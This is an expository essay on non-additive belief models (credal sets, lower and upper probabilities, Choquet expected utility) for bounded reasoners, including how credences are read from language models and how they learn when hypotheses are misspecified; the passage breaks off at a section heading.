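# Non-additive models of belief for bounded artificial reasoners

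## What additive probability demands, and why limited reasoners fall short

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). The standard theory of credence, Bayesian epistemology, takes its rules from probability theory. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, gives two norms that most Bayesians accept: a reasoner's credences should form a probability function, and after learning something, the reasoner should adopt its earlier credences conditional on what it learned. The first norm includes additivity. If two events cannot both happen, the credence that one or the other happens must equal the sum of their separate credences.

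People and language models often break this rule. Some violations are plain mistakes, and others come from limits that every physical reasoner has. Statisticians, psychologists and computer scientists have built models of belief that drop additivity. One replaces the single probability with a set of probabilities. Another, Dempster-Shafer theory, puts weights of evidence on groups of possibilities. A third attaches credence to the description of an event, so rewording a question can change the answer. It is an open question whether any of these models fits a capable but limited AI system better than ordinary probability, perhaps with some random error added.

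### One broken device

Suppose a device has failed from exactly one of three causes, A, B or C. An event is any set of these possibilities, such as "A or B" or "not A". A technician has credence 0.5 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.2 in C. Additivity then determines the credence in every other event. For example, "A or B" gets 0.8, "B or C" gets 0.5, and "A, B or C" gets 1.

Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, states the axioms for statements, which is the form that matters for a reasoner who thinks in sentences:

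1. Every credence lies between 0 and 1.
2. A logical truth has credence 1.
3. If S and T cannot both be true, then P(S or T) = P(S) + P(T).

Two strong requirements follow from the axioms, though neither is obvious. One is that credences must be extensional, meaning that the same event gets the same number under every description. "The cause is A" and "the cause is neither B nor C" must therefore both get 0.5. To see why, take two logically equivalent statements S and T. S and not-T cannot both be true, so by the third axiom P(S or not-T) = P(S) + P(not-T). Since "S or not-T" is a logical truth, that sum is 1. The same argument with T in place of S gives P(T) + P(not-T) = 1, and hence P(S) = P(T).

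The other requirement is logical omniscience. The second axiom applies to every logical truth, including those whose shortest proofs are extremely long. The requirement also extends to ordinary beliefs, because a reasoner who is certain of some premises must be certain of everything that follows from them. If S entails T, then S excludes not-T, so P(S) + P(not-T) is at most 1. If P(S) = 1, then P(not-T) = 0 and P(T) = 1.

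### Two ways to fall short

A bounded reasoner has limited computation, memory or hypotheses, so it does not see everything that follows from its beliefs. Suppose the device's manual says that the controller's fault code is prime exactly when the cause is A. The code is 10403. Given the manual, "the cause is A" and "10403 is prime" are either both true or both false. About one in nine numbers of that size is prime, so a technician with no time to check for factors might reasonably assign probability 0.11 to "10403 is prime" while leaving "the cause is A" at 0.5. But 10403 is 101 times 103, so under the axioms anyone certain of the rules of arithmetic should assign 0 to both statements.

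Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that, because satisfying the laws of probability takes computation, nobody should expect estimates from a limited computation to satisfy them. The statistician I. J. Good had already written in 1977 of "dynamic probabilities", which shift as a calculation proceeds even without new evidence. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald left open the problem of how to revise the axioms of probability for such estimates. Critch and Krueger still knew of no satisfactory axiomatic theory in 2020, though they describe one serious attempt, a theory of uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

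The second limit is that the list of hypotheses may leave out the true one. Suppose a corroded connector broke the device, and the technician has never thought of connectors. The technician's credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in causes A, B and C already sum to 1, which leaves zero for connectors, and conditioning on evidence cannot raise a credence from zero. Worse, evidence against the whole list can look like evidence for one item on it. Suppose a voltage reading has probability 0.01 if the cause is A and 0.001 if it is B or C. Seeing that reading raises the technician's credence in A from 0.5 to about 0.91, even though the reading was improbable under A too. Adding the hypothesis "something else" helps only if the technician can say how probable the reading would be under it, which is hard for a cause one cannot describe.

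More thinking would fix the first failure, but it would fix the second only if it produced a new hypothesis. A model of belief that handles one failure well may not help with the other.

### Why checking coherence is hard

Credences are coherent if one additive probability could produce them all. Anyone can check this in seconds when there are three possibilities, all listed. But reasoners usually hold credences in a number of related statements instead, and each possibility, or world, is a combination of true and false that the statements allow. With $n$ basic statements there are up to $2^n$ worlds, so a hundred statements can give more than $10^{30}$.

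An example from Finger shows that incoherence can be hard to notice. A doctor believes that a disease appears only when at least two of three genes are present, and studies of patients find each gene in 60 per cent of them. Each figure looks plausible on its own, but together they imply that patients have an average of 1.8 of the genes, when every patient should have at least two. No probability distribution fits both the belief and the figures, so a bettor who noticed could make a sure profit from the doctor (a Dutch book).

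Credences are coherent if a total weight of 1 can be spread over the worlds so that, for each statement, the worlds where it is true carry weight equal to its credence. Checking this for k statements means looking for weights that satisfy k + 1 equations in as many as $2^n$ unknowns, where n is the number of atomic statements. This problem is NP-complete, a result that Finger credits to Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988).

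A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. For coherence, the certificate is a list of worlds with their weights, which a computer can check by addition. The list can be short because, by a theorem of geometry, if any weighting of worlds matches k credences, then one using at most k + 1 worlds does too. Forty credences therefore need at most 41 worlds.

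The other half shows that the problem is as hard as anything in NP. Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. If a reasoner gives credence 1 to every condition in a SAT instance, those credences are coherent exactly when some world makes all the conditions true. A fast coherence checker would therefore solve SAT quickly, which would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP. Finger notes that checking coherence stays NP-complete even for some families of statements whose plain satisfiability is easy to decide, so the logic is not the only source of difficulty.

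NP-completeness describes the worst case of checking credences that someone has already stated, so a bounded reasoner may still be able to produce coherent credences with little computation. It could pick a possible world arbitrarily and assign 1 to every statement true in that world and 0 to the rest. Its credences would be perfectly coherent but useless as forecasts. Coherence becomes difficult when the credences must also respect everything the reasoner already knows. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) points out that testing every group of logically linked statements up to a fixed size takes only polynomial time, so a machine can be coherent on groups up to that size and incoherent on larger ones.

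Checking consistency remains hard in the worst case when a set of probabilities replaces the single one. Halpern and Pucella proved in *A logic for reasoning about upper probabilities* that the problem is also NP-complete for upper probabilities, the highest values that a set of probabilities gives to events. Any argument for using sets of probabilities in a limited reasoner must therefore rest on other advantages.

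### What changed in October 2026

For 27 years computer scientists could rely on a stronger claim, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. It held that any algorithm for 3-SAT (satisfiability with three variables per condition) needs time at least $2^{cn}$ in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero. Since 3-SAT is a special case of coherence checking, the hypothesis implied that checking coherence also takes exponential time in the worst case.

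The exponential time hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that runs in time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, ignoring a polynomial factor, and this exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a second refutation a day later. An internal Claude model had found the core of that refutation on 16 October without human input. The hypothesis therefore can't support the argument that limited reasoners must be incoherent because coherence requires exponential time.

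Its conclusion could still be true. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow observed in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false, and that the new method does not help with problems whose translation into 3-SAT increases the number of variables too much. Coherence checking looks like one of these problems, at least with the known translation into SAT, which Finger reports increases the number of variables cubically. That increase cancels the gain from the new method.

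NP-completeness does not depend on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Whether any NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm is the P versus NP question, which was still open in November 2026 (Fortnow, *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Computational Complexity). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) replaces ETH with a 1990 conjecture by Stearns and Hunt that no algorithm solves satisfiability on inputs of length L in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with this conjecture. The paper proves that the bound carries over to any problem into which 3-SAT can be translated without making the input much longer. Coherence checking is not among its examples, but it qualifies because the translation only adds "credence 1" to each condition. If the conjecture holds, checking coherence still takes very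 nearly exponential time in the worst case.

The algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic change nothing for a machine that somebody could build. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (the conditions of a formula). Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, lowered the point at which Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best older methods to about $2^{420}$ clauses in the most favourable case, which is still far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe.

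### Four things "describes" can mean

Suppose a language model is asked about the three causes one at a time and outputs probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.25, which sum to 1.15. The claim that a non-additive theory describes this reasoner could mean any of four things.

A non-additive theory of a system's beliefs could make any of four claims. The first is that the theory fits the system's answers, including answers to questions nobody has asked yet. This claim is the easiest to test but the weakest, since additive credences plus noise may fit just as well. The second is that the theory describes the computation that produces the answers. A system that recalls a handful of past failures for each question and counts them would give credences whose sums vary around 1, even though it stores nothing non-additive. The third is about design. An engineer may have built the system to carry a set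 of probabilities, which remains true whatever answers it gives. The fourth is about how the system ought to reason. In that case, a sum of 1.15 is not evidence against ordinary probability, because a system can violate a rule it ought to follow.

Lopez-Wild describes a continuing dispute over the last sense. Jennifer Carr (2022) defends norms for ideal reasoners. She argues that theories for bounded reasoners treat poor memory as an excuse but not bias or bad heuristics, and that only convention separates the two. David Thorstad (2024) replies that the distinction depends on the fixed architecture of a mind, and that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. He accepts that what is rational then varies with ability. Lopez-Wild looks for a middle way, and requires only that a Turing machine, an idealised computer without limits on time or memory, could satisfy the norm. That requirement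 is too weak for the present question, because such a machine can work through all $2^n$ worlds and eventually finish. Full coherence would therefore still be required of reasoners that could never finish.

### Reading a credence off a language model

All four senses assume that the reasoner has credences and that someone can find out what they are. Finding out a language model's credences requires a readout, a method for getting a probability out of the model, and there are several.

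The first method uses the probabilities that a language model computes at each step for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An experimenter can ask whether the cause is A and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The second is to ask the model to write down a number. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) does this by presenting only the evidence and the event, without payoffs, and averaging five answers. The same paper also uses the third method, which is to infer the credence from the model's choices. In its insurance version, a premium of 100 might buy a payout of 250 if the event happens. Someone who cares only about expected money should buy this insurance when their credence is above 0.4. Other payouts set other thresholds, and the model's credence is taken to lie between the thresholds where its choices switch.

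These methods can disagree for uninteresting reasons, such as the response scale. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has models pick one of ten verbal classes, each a tenth wide, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". If the technician's coherent probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are each placed in the class that begins at that value and then read as the class midpoint, they become 0.55, 0.35 and 0.25. These sum to 1.15, so the scale alone can make coherent beliefs look non-additive.

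Keeling and Street argue, in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), that token probabilities belong to pieces of text, and that it is unclear how to turn them into credences in what the text means. For example, a model may split its probability among "A", "cause A" and "the first one", which can all give the same answer. They also distrust written confidence, and think the spread of answers over repeated trials might be a reliable guide only under certain conditions. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives evidence that written confidence and token probabilities measure different things. In four models that do not reason at length before answering, written confidence was a much better predictor of whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. Token probabilities followed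 correctness more closely.

On a hard ten-option test, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found written confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token confidence on the same questions. Those models got only 16 to 29 per cent of the questions right, however, and written confidence seems more informative in stronger models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a single written probability from the best models had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all their other responses, but the share was much lower for weak models. This supports using the written number to summarise how a strong model will answer and act. It does not settle which readout is best calibrated, a question on which earlier studies conflict. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how one measures, even when the answers are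 identical.

A test of additivity therefore has to measure every probability in the same way. If a model's token probability for "A or B" does not equal the sum of the numbers the model writes for A and B, the mismatch may come from using two different methods of measurement, and the model's beliefs could still be additive.

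## Sets of probabilities and lower and upper bounds

Even a reliable readout gives only a number, which does not show how much evidence supports it. A reasoner may report 0.5 for heads because it has seen a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses, or because it knows nothing about the coin. A credal set can record this difference by representing one state of belief with a set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution. The name comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, and the statistician Peter Walley wrote an influential book on the theory in 1991. The set for the familiar coin contains only the distribution that gives heads a probability of 0.5, while the set for the unknown coin might contain every distribution, with probabilities of heads ranging from 0 to 1.

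The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. In betting terms, the lower probability is the highest price at which the reasoner would buy a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which it would sell that bet. The upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability of its negation, since the distribution that gives the most to "A" gives the least to "not A".

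In the broken device example, the technician might know from records that cause B is one and a half times as common as cause C, but only that the probability of A is between 0.4 and 0.7. The credal set then contains one distribution for each probability of A in that range. Three of these distributions appear here, with the bounds for the whole set.

| | A | B | C | A or B | B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
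| Distribution with A at 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Distribution with A at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Distribution with A at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Lower probability | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Upper probability | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The lower and upper bounds are not additive, even though each distribution in the set is. The lower probabilities of A and B sum to 0.58, but the lower probability of "A or B" is 0.76. Their upper probabilities sum to 1.06, but the upper probability of "A or B" is 0.88.

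This holds for any credal set. Let E and F be events that exclude each other. Every distribution p in the set satisfies

$$p(E \text{ or } F) = p(E) + p(F) \ge \underline{P}(E) + \underline{P}(F),$$

where $\underline{P}$ is the lower probability. Since the inequality holds for every member, it holds for the member that gives "E or F" the least, so the lower probabilities of E and F sum to at most the lower probability of "E or F". The same argument with the inequality reversed shows that upper probabilities sum to at least the upper probability of the union. A gap opens only when different distributions supply the extreme values. B and C both reach their minimum in the distribution with A at 0.7, so their lower probabilities add up exactly, to 0.30.

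The lower probabilities of a complete list of mutually exclusive causes therefore sum to at most 1, and the upper probabilities sum to at least 1. If a language model gives 0.55, 0.35 and 0.25 for the three causes, these values sum to 1.15, so they could be upper probabilities but not lower ones.

The intervals also contain less information than the set. The values 0.58, 0.18 and 0.24 for A, B and C sum to 1 and fit all three intervals, but they make C more likely than B, and no distribution in the set does that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) stresses this point because several objections to credal sets depend on looking only at the intervals.

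Levi and Walley both insisted on distinguishing a reasoner's imprecise credence from an observer's imprecise knowledge of that credence. A researcher who can narrow a model's credence only to between 0.4 and 0.7 may write down a set of probabilities, but that set describes the researcher's ignorance, and the model may still have one exact credence. If it does, its choices will always match those of some single distribution in the set, unlike a famous pattern of human choices that no single distribution matches.

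### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and each of the following bets pays 1 if it wins.

| Bet wins on | Probability of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Blue | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer the bet on red to the bet on blue, and also prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". Let r, b and y be the credences in the three colours. For someone who maximises expected winnings, the first preference requires r > b, while the second requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. No additive probability satisfies both. The second pair of bets is the first pair with yellow added as a winning colour to both, so the choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle (*Self-Confirming Equilibrium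 under Model Misspecification*, 2026), under which a preference between two acts should not depend on what happens where they give the same result.

A credal set containing every possible mix of blue and yellow explains both choices if people compare bets by their worst case. The lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, while it is 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". Putting a probability on each mix instead would not explain the choices, because averaging over the mixes gives a single distribution, and a reasoner who bets using that average is additive again.

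A defender of single probabilities can say that the amount of evidence shows up in how far a credence would move after one more observation. One more toss barely changes a credence based on a hundred earlier tosses, but may greatly change an uninformed one. This difference does not affect the expected value of a bet on the next toss, so it cannot explain why anyone would prefer to bet on the familiar coin.

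The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein instead explain the pattern as a habit of suspicion carried over from ordinary life, where a person who offers a bet with hidden odds may well know something about them. A model with single probabilities can represent this suspicion. Researchers also dispute how common the pattern is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments that found it less often than its fame suggests, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) argues that attitudes vary so much between people that researchers should analyse each person's choices separately. The urn example therefore shows that some possible choices need more than one distribution, but not that human beliefs generally do.

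### Choosing when the distributions disagree

A credal set alone does not determine what to do, because its members may give different rankings of the options. Suppose the technician puts the probability of A between 0.4 and 0.7 and can choose one of four options.

| Option | Expected value if A is at 0.4 | Expected value if A is at 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 if the cause is A | 40 | 70 | 40 |
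| 90 if the cause is A | 36 | 63 | 36 |
| 100 if the cause is not A | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 45 for certain | 45 | 45 | 45 |

A technician who maximises the worst-case expectation takes the certain 45. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility, and *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) credits it to Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989).

Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits only options that are best under at least one distribution in the set. It rules out the certain 45, which the worst-case rule selects. Under every distribution, either A or "not A" has a probability of at least 0.5, so one of the two bets paying 100 is worth at least 50.

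Maximality is more permissive. The technician discards an option only if a single rival beats it under every distribution. The 45 survives because the bet on A is worth less than 45 when A has probability 0.4, and the bet on "not A" is worth less than 45 when A has probability 0.7. The technician discards the bet paying 90 because the otherwise identical bet paying 100 always beats it. A still weaker rule, interval dominance, discards an option only if its best case falls below some rival's worst case. All four options pass, including the bet paying 90, because the rule compares only the intervals, which don't show that the two bets on A rise and fall together.

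These differences affect how much a credal set can predict. E-admissibility and maximality allow the common choices in Ellsberg's urn, but they also allow the opposite ones. Only the worst-case rule predicts the common choices, and it does so by assuming extreme caution.

Schmeidler's other 1989 proposal, Choquet expected utility, uses a capacity instead of a credal set. A capacity assigns 0 to the impossible event, 1 to the certain event, and never a lower number to an event than to any part of it. To value a bet, the reasoner starts with the lowest payoff. For each higher payoff in turn, it adds the difference from the payoff just below, multiplied by the capacity of the event "I get at least this higher payoff". If the capacity is additive, the result is the ordinary expected value.

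Because a lower probability is a capacity, a bet can be given a Choquet value as well as a worst-case expectation, and the two can differ. Suppose two coins are each known to be fair but are linked in an unknown way: they may always match, never match, or follow any mixture of the two patterns. A bet pays 1 for each head. Its expected value is 1 whatever the link, so its worst-case expectation is also 1. Its Choquet value is the lower probability of at least one head plus the lower probability of two heads. The first is 0.5, reached when the coins always match, and the second is 0, reached when they never match, so the Choquet value is 0.5. A reasoner choosing between the bet and a certain 0.75 would therefore keep the bet if it used the worst-case expectation, but take the 0.75 if it used the Choquet value.

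The Choquet calculation is more pessimistic because it uses a different worst distribution at each step, although the coins cannot both always match and never match. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, state the general result. The Choquet value never exceeds the worst-case expectation, and the two are equal whenever the lower probability is 2-monotone, meaning that for any two events, overlapping or not,

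$$\underline{P}(E \text{ or } F) + \underline{P}(E \text{ and } F) \ge \underline{P}(E) + \underline{P}(F).$$

The coins violate this. With E and F as heads on each coin, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 1.

### When learning widens the interval

The same two coins illustrate the best-known objection to credal sets. Before anyone looks, the probability of heads on the first coin is exactly 0.5 under every distribution. Let m be the probability that the coins match, which can be anything from 0 to 1. If the reasoner sees that the second coin landed heads, the probability of heads on the first becomes m, so the exact credence of 0.5 widens to the interval from 0 to 1. If the second coin landed tails, the probability becomes 1 − m, which has the same range. This widening is called dilation. The philosopher Roger White made it prominent in 2010 with a puzzle of the same structure, about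 a painted coin with an unknown proposition written on one side.

White objected that the second coin seems irrelevant to a reasoner who has no idea how the coins are linked. White also argued that the reasoner knows in advance that its credence will be the whole interval whatever it sees, so if present credences should match expected future ones, it should have had the whole interval from the start.

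The second coin is irrelevant, as the complaint assumes, only if m is exactly 0.5. Under every other distribution in the set it is evidence, and its direction depends on the distribution. If each member of a committee of ordinary Bayesians held a different one of these distributions, they would start in agreement, update correctly, and end up disagreeing.

The reply to the other complaint depends on the difference between a credal set and the intervals derived from it. The distribution that moves to m after heads moves to 1 − m after tails. Since heads and tails are equally likely, its expected future credence is 0.5, as the principle requires. The two later credal sets give the same interval for the first coin, but they are different sets, because the reasoner is certain of heads on the second coin in one and of tails in the other.

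I think these replies succeed as a defence of the representation, but a practical cost remains.

Suppose the reasoner follows the worst-case rule and can choose between a bet that pays 100 if the first coin landed heads and a certain 45. Before looking at the second coin, it values the bet at 50 and takes it. After looking, it values the bet at 0, the worst case, and takes the 45. It would therefore pay up to 5 to avoid seeing free evidence. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a reasoner with a single probability never expects to lose by looking. His full result does not hold for credal sets, though Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that part of it does.

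### When learning changes nothing

A reasoner that starts with no opinion at all runs into the opposite trouble, belief inertia. Take the voltage reading that has probability 0.01 if the cause is A and 0.001 otherwise. If x is the starting probability of A, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(A \mid \text{reading}) = \frac{0.01x}{0.001 + 0.009x}.$$

This is 0 when x is 0, 1 when x is 1, and takes every value in between as x varies. So a technician who starts with the interval from 0 to 1 for A ends with the same interval, and a thousand more readings would not change it.

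Walley accepted this. He thought complete ignorance was a trivial state that nobody should expect to be useful, and that starting sets almost as wide behave well. For example, if the technician starts with A between 0.01 and 0.99, one reading moves the interval to roughly 0.09 to 0.999, and three independent readings move its lower end to 0.91. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that the fully vague state is never a legitimate state of belief. Under both replies, the reasoner must still choose how wide to make its starting interval, and its evidence does not settle that choice. The choice matters because starting lower ends of 0.01 and 0.000001 lead to quite different conclusions after three readings.

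Another proposal changes the updating rule so that the reasoner drops distributions that gave the evidence a very low probability. For example, the technician might drop every distribution that made the reading less than half as probable as the best one did. That removes all values of x below about 0.44, and the interval after updating runs from 0.89 to 1. The reasoner can then learn even from complete ignorance. However, "half" is an arbitrary threshold, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the idea still needs a precise formulation.

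### What a bounded reasoner gains

Credal sets were designed mainly to handle sparse evidence rather than limited computation. Their defenders hold that even a reasoner with unlimited computing power should sometimes lack an exact credence. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield holds instead that evidence always supports an exact credence, but that reasoners with limited capacity need not have one.

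On her view a credal set would describe a bounded reasoner well, but the mathematics does not cooperate. Every distribution in the set obeys the axioms, so every one gives probability 1 to each logical truth. The technician who has not yet factored 10403 wants a credence of about 0.11 that it is prime. Every member of the set assigns 0, so the lower and upper probabilities are both 0. An event also has the same interval under every description. Nor does the set help with the corroded connector that the technician never considered, because distributions over A, B and C all give it nothing. (Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning, uses sets of distributions to address that problem.)

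Using a set of probabilities doesn't reduce computation either. Checking consistency is still NP-complete, and routine calculations take more work. With five distributions, the reasoner has to do each calculation five times, and with a set defined by constraints, it has to search for the lowest and highest values.

Intervals save a reasoner work in one way, because it does not have to specify how events are related. Suppose it knows that one part of a machine works with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.6, but not how their failures are related. The probability that both work must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. An additive reasoner has to choose a value in that range, such as 0.42 if it assumes independence, and so assumes a relationship for which it has no evidence. A reasoner that uses intervals can report the bounds instead. If it lacks the time to find the tightest bounds for a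 large group of statements, it can report wider ones, which are less informative but still correct.

Training a machine to report such intervals honestly is harder than training it to report single probabilities honestly. For single probabilities, strictly proper scoring rules give a reasoner its best expected score only when it reports its actual credence. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in 2012 that no rule giving a single numerical score has this property for imprecise probabilities.

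### A language model built with a credal set

Engineers can avoid that difficulty by constructing the set directly. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) train five adapters (small sets of additional weights) for a frozen language model, using the same data but different settings and samples. Each adapter gives a distribution over answers, and the smallest and largest of the five values for an answer become its lower and upper probabilities. The system commits to an answer only if its lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative, a condition called interval dominance. Otherwise it returns every answer not dominated by another.

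One of their examples shows why the choice of events matters. The adapters were given a passage and asked what families make for Diwali. They agreed on "special holiday meals" but disagreed about whether to capitalize "special". Their probabilities for the lower-case first token "special" ranged from 0.029 to 0.938, so the system could not choose a first token. A second version of the method therefore generates complete answers, groups those with the same meaning, and adds the probability of any unexplored answers to every upper bound.

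The researchers tested the method on three models with seven to nine billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73 to 91 per cent of the time, and 89 to 98 per cent of those answers were right. On a conversational reading test, the version that groups meanings committed to an answer on 31 to 48 per cent of questions. This fell to 4 to 8 per cent when the researchers replaced the passage with a wrong one.

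The fairest comparison is with the same five adapters averaged into one distribution, since that isolates what the set contributes. When each method answered the 80 per cent of questions it was surest of, the credal version of the Gemma model scored 85.0 per cent on the reading test and the average scored 84.5. On another test the average was ahead, 92.0 to 91.5. In a few other cases the credal version gained about eight points. The bounds helped more in detecting replaced passages, though not for every model. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training several adapters, while keeping their distributions separate adds less and does so less consistently.

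The adapters also share one base model, so they can all be confidently wrong together, and running them takes five times as much compute as running one. The non-additive bounds come from the system's design. Each adapter still computes an ordinary additive distribution, and the results do not show that language models built without this design have credal sets.

### Asking language models for intervals

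In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) prompted existing models for a probability interval for each answer, from the lowest plausible probability to the highest defensible one. They measured a model's ignorance as 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities, which is the shortfall from additivity.

In a test, GPT-5 mini had to infer a rule for transforming strings of letters from examples. With more examples, the model made fewer errors and the interval measure fell, while an ordinary confidence question continued to show high uncertainty. When the researchers instead added random variation that no number of examples could remove, the uncertainty shown by the confidence question rose and the interval measure stayed nearly flat. The intervals seem to separate what the model could still learn from random variation.

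On real questions, the advantage was uneven. The researchers scored each method by how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a difficult multiple-choice test, intervals raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.733 to 0.786, but GPT-5's only from 0.859 to 0.862.

None of this shows that the models' beliefs are non-additive. The prompt requires the model's lower probabilities to sum to no more than 1, and a program repeats the question until they do, so the pattern that would indicate a credal set is partly a result of the instructions. Yang and colleagues also found that the models' own answers matched the answer with the highest lower probability more often than the choices of the other decision rules. That fits worst-case reasoning, but the rules based on single probabilities used different prompts, which could account for some of the difference.

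### Ambiguity aversion in language models

Choices between known and unknown odds test the model more directly, because they don't require asking for an interval. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models a bet with a known 50 per cent chance of winning and a matching bet with unknown odds. They report that the models almost always avoided the unknown odds, and did so more strongly than people do. Their main test model, the small Qwen3-4B, otherwise behaved much like a maximiser of expected value. When the odds were stated, it switched between a certain sum and a gamble almost exactly where the two had equal expected value.

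A credal set with the worst-case rule predicts that contrast, but a preference for the known odds does not by itself show that the model reasons this way. A model that avoids a bet on red from the unknown urn may simply have a credence below 0.5 in red. Its choices rule out an additive probability only if it also avoids the bet on black, since the two credences would then sum to less than 1. Inducing "sadness" also shifted the preference. The model avoided the unknown mix less when the researchers induced it by altering the model's internal activity, and slightly more when they induced it through the prompt. The information about the odds was the same throughout, so the choices seem to depend on more than a stable set of probabilities.

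Results from small or old models may not carry over to current ones. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave classic questions about preferences to GPT-4-era models and found that larger and newer models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six questions, while the older Claude 2 did so for only one. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found a different trend in more recent models. When choosing between a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens and a certain amount, most of the newest models made choices close to expected value, and rewording the question hardly mattered. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and the certain amount it treated as equal to the gamble changed by up to 1.5 tokens depending on how the question was presented.

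Every gamble in that benchmark had stated odds, so a credal set would contain only one distribution and could not explain the caution observed there. A test of ambiguity still needs that caution as a baseline, because if a model is already cautious when the odds are known, only the additional caution it shows when they are unknown, in bets on both colours, would count as evidence for lower probabilities.

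## Learning when the true world is not among the hypotheses

Learning theorists use the term realizability for the assumption that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses and starts with a probability above zero. The assumption fails for the technician, who never considered the corroded connector. When realizability holds, a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that a Bayesian learner's forecasts of its observations converge on the true probabilities. Without realizability, there is no general guarantee of this.

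An agent smaller than its world cannot count on the true world being among its hypotheses. The agent has to compute what each hypothesis predicts, so every hypothesis must take less computation than the agent does. But the world contains the agent, along with people and machines that may be more complex than the agent.

Adding hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because the larger set still leaves out some possible worlds. For any program that forecasts bits one at a time, there is a sequence whose next bit is 0 whenever the program gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. The program never gives the actual bit a probability above one half. A slightly larger program could generate the whole sequence, and so could a rival who can simulate the agent.

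### A learner that grows surer of the wrong answer

A false assumption can be fairly harmless. Suppose a learner assumes that a series of tosses comes from a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and initially treats every bias as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, its credence in heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the tosses alternate between heads and tails, the learner misses the pattern, but its credence settles near one half, which matches the overall frequency of heads.

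Now suppose the tosses come in blocks that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on. After 127 tosses the learner has seen 85 heads. Its credence in heads is 2/3, and it is about 95 per cent sure that the bias lies between 0.58 and 0.75. The next 128 tosses all land tails, and before each of the first 43 the learner still thinks heads more likely. By the end of the block it is about 95 per cent sure that the bias lies between 0.28 and 0.39. The learner's credence never stops swinging, and its intervals get narrower each time because it has more data.

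### Hypotheses that leave things open

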